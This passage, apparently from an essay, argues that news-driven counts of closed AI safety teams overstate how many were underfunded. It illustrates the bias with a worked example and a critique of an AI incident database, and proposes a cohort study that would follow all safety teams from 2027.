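All four cases are well known because somebody complained, leaked or resigned. Journalists rarely write about safety teams that keep their budgets. For example, Microsoft's AI Red Team had been running for about seven years when it published its lessons, but it gets far less attention than the team Microsoft closed.

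Starved teams probably get more coverage than other safety teams that close. Suppose 50 teams close, ten of which had been starved. Eight of those ten make the news because angry former members talk to journalists, but only ten of the other 40 do. Starved teams then make up 44 per cent of the 18 closures the public knows about, but only 20 per cent of all closures.

Databases built from news stories have the same problem. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* is an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents. It classifies the reported end of the preparedness team as a hazard and states the closure as fact, although OpenAI denies it. Because such a monitor records only incidents and hazards, it leaves out safety teams that carry on as usual.

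Counting closed teams can also understate underfunding. Some companies close teams without anyone outside noticing, especially if the people who leave have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. A company that never had a dedicated team has none to close, so the count leaves it out even if it underfunds safety more than any other company.

A better study would start with a list of every dedicated safety team at the largest AI companies on, say, 1 January 2027, and follow all of them for several years. Researchers would record each team's staff, compute and refused requests every quarter, before anyone knew which teams would close. They could then compare the teams that closed with those that survived. If the survivors had been just as short of resources, underfunding would be a poor explanation for the closures, even if it harmed safety.
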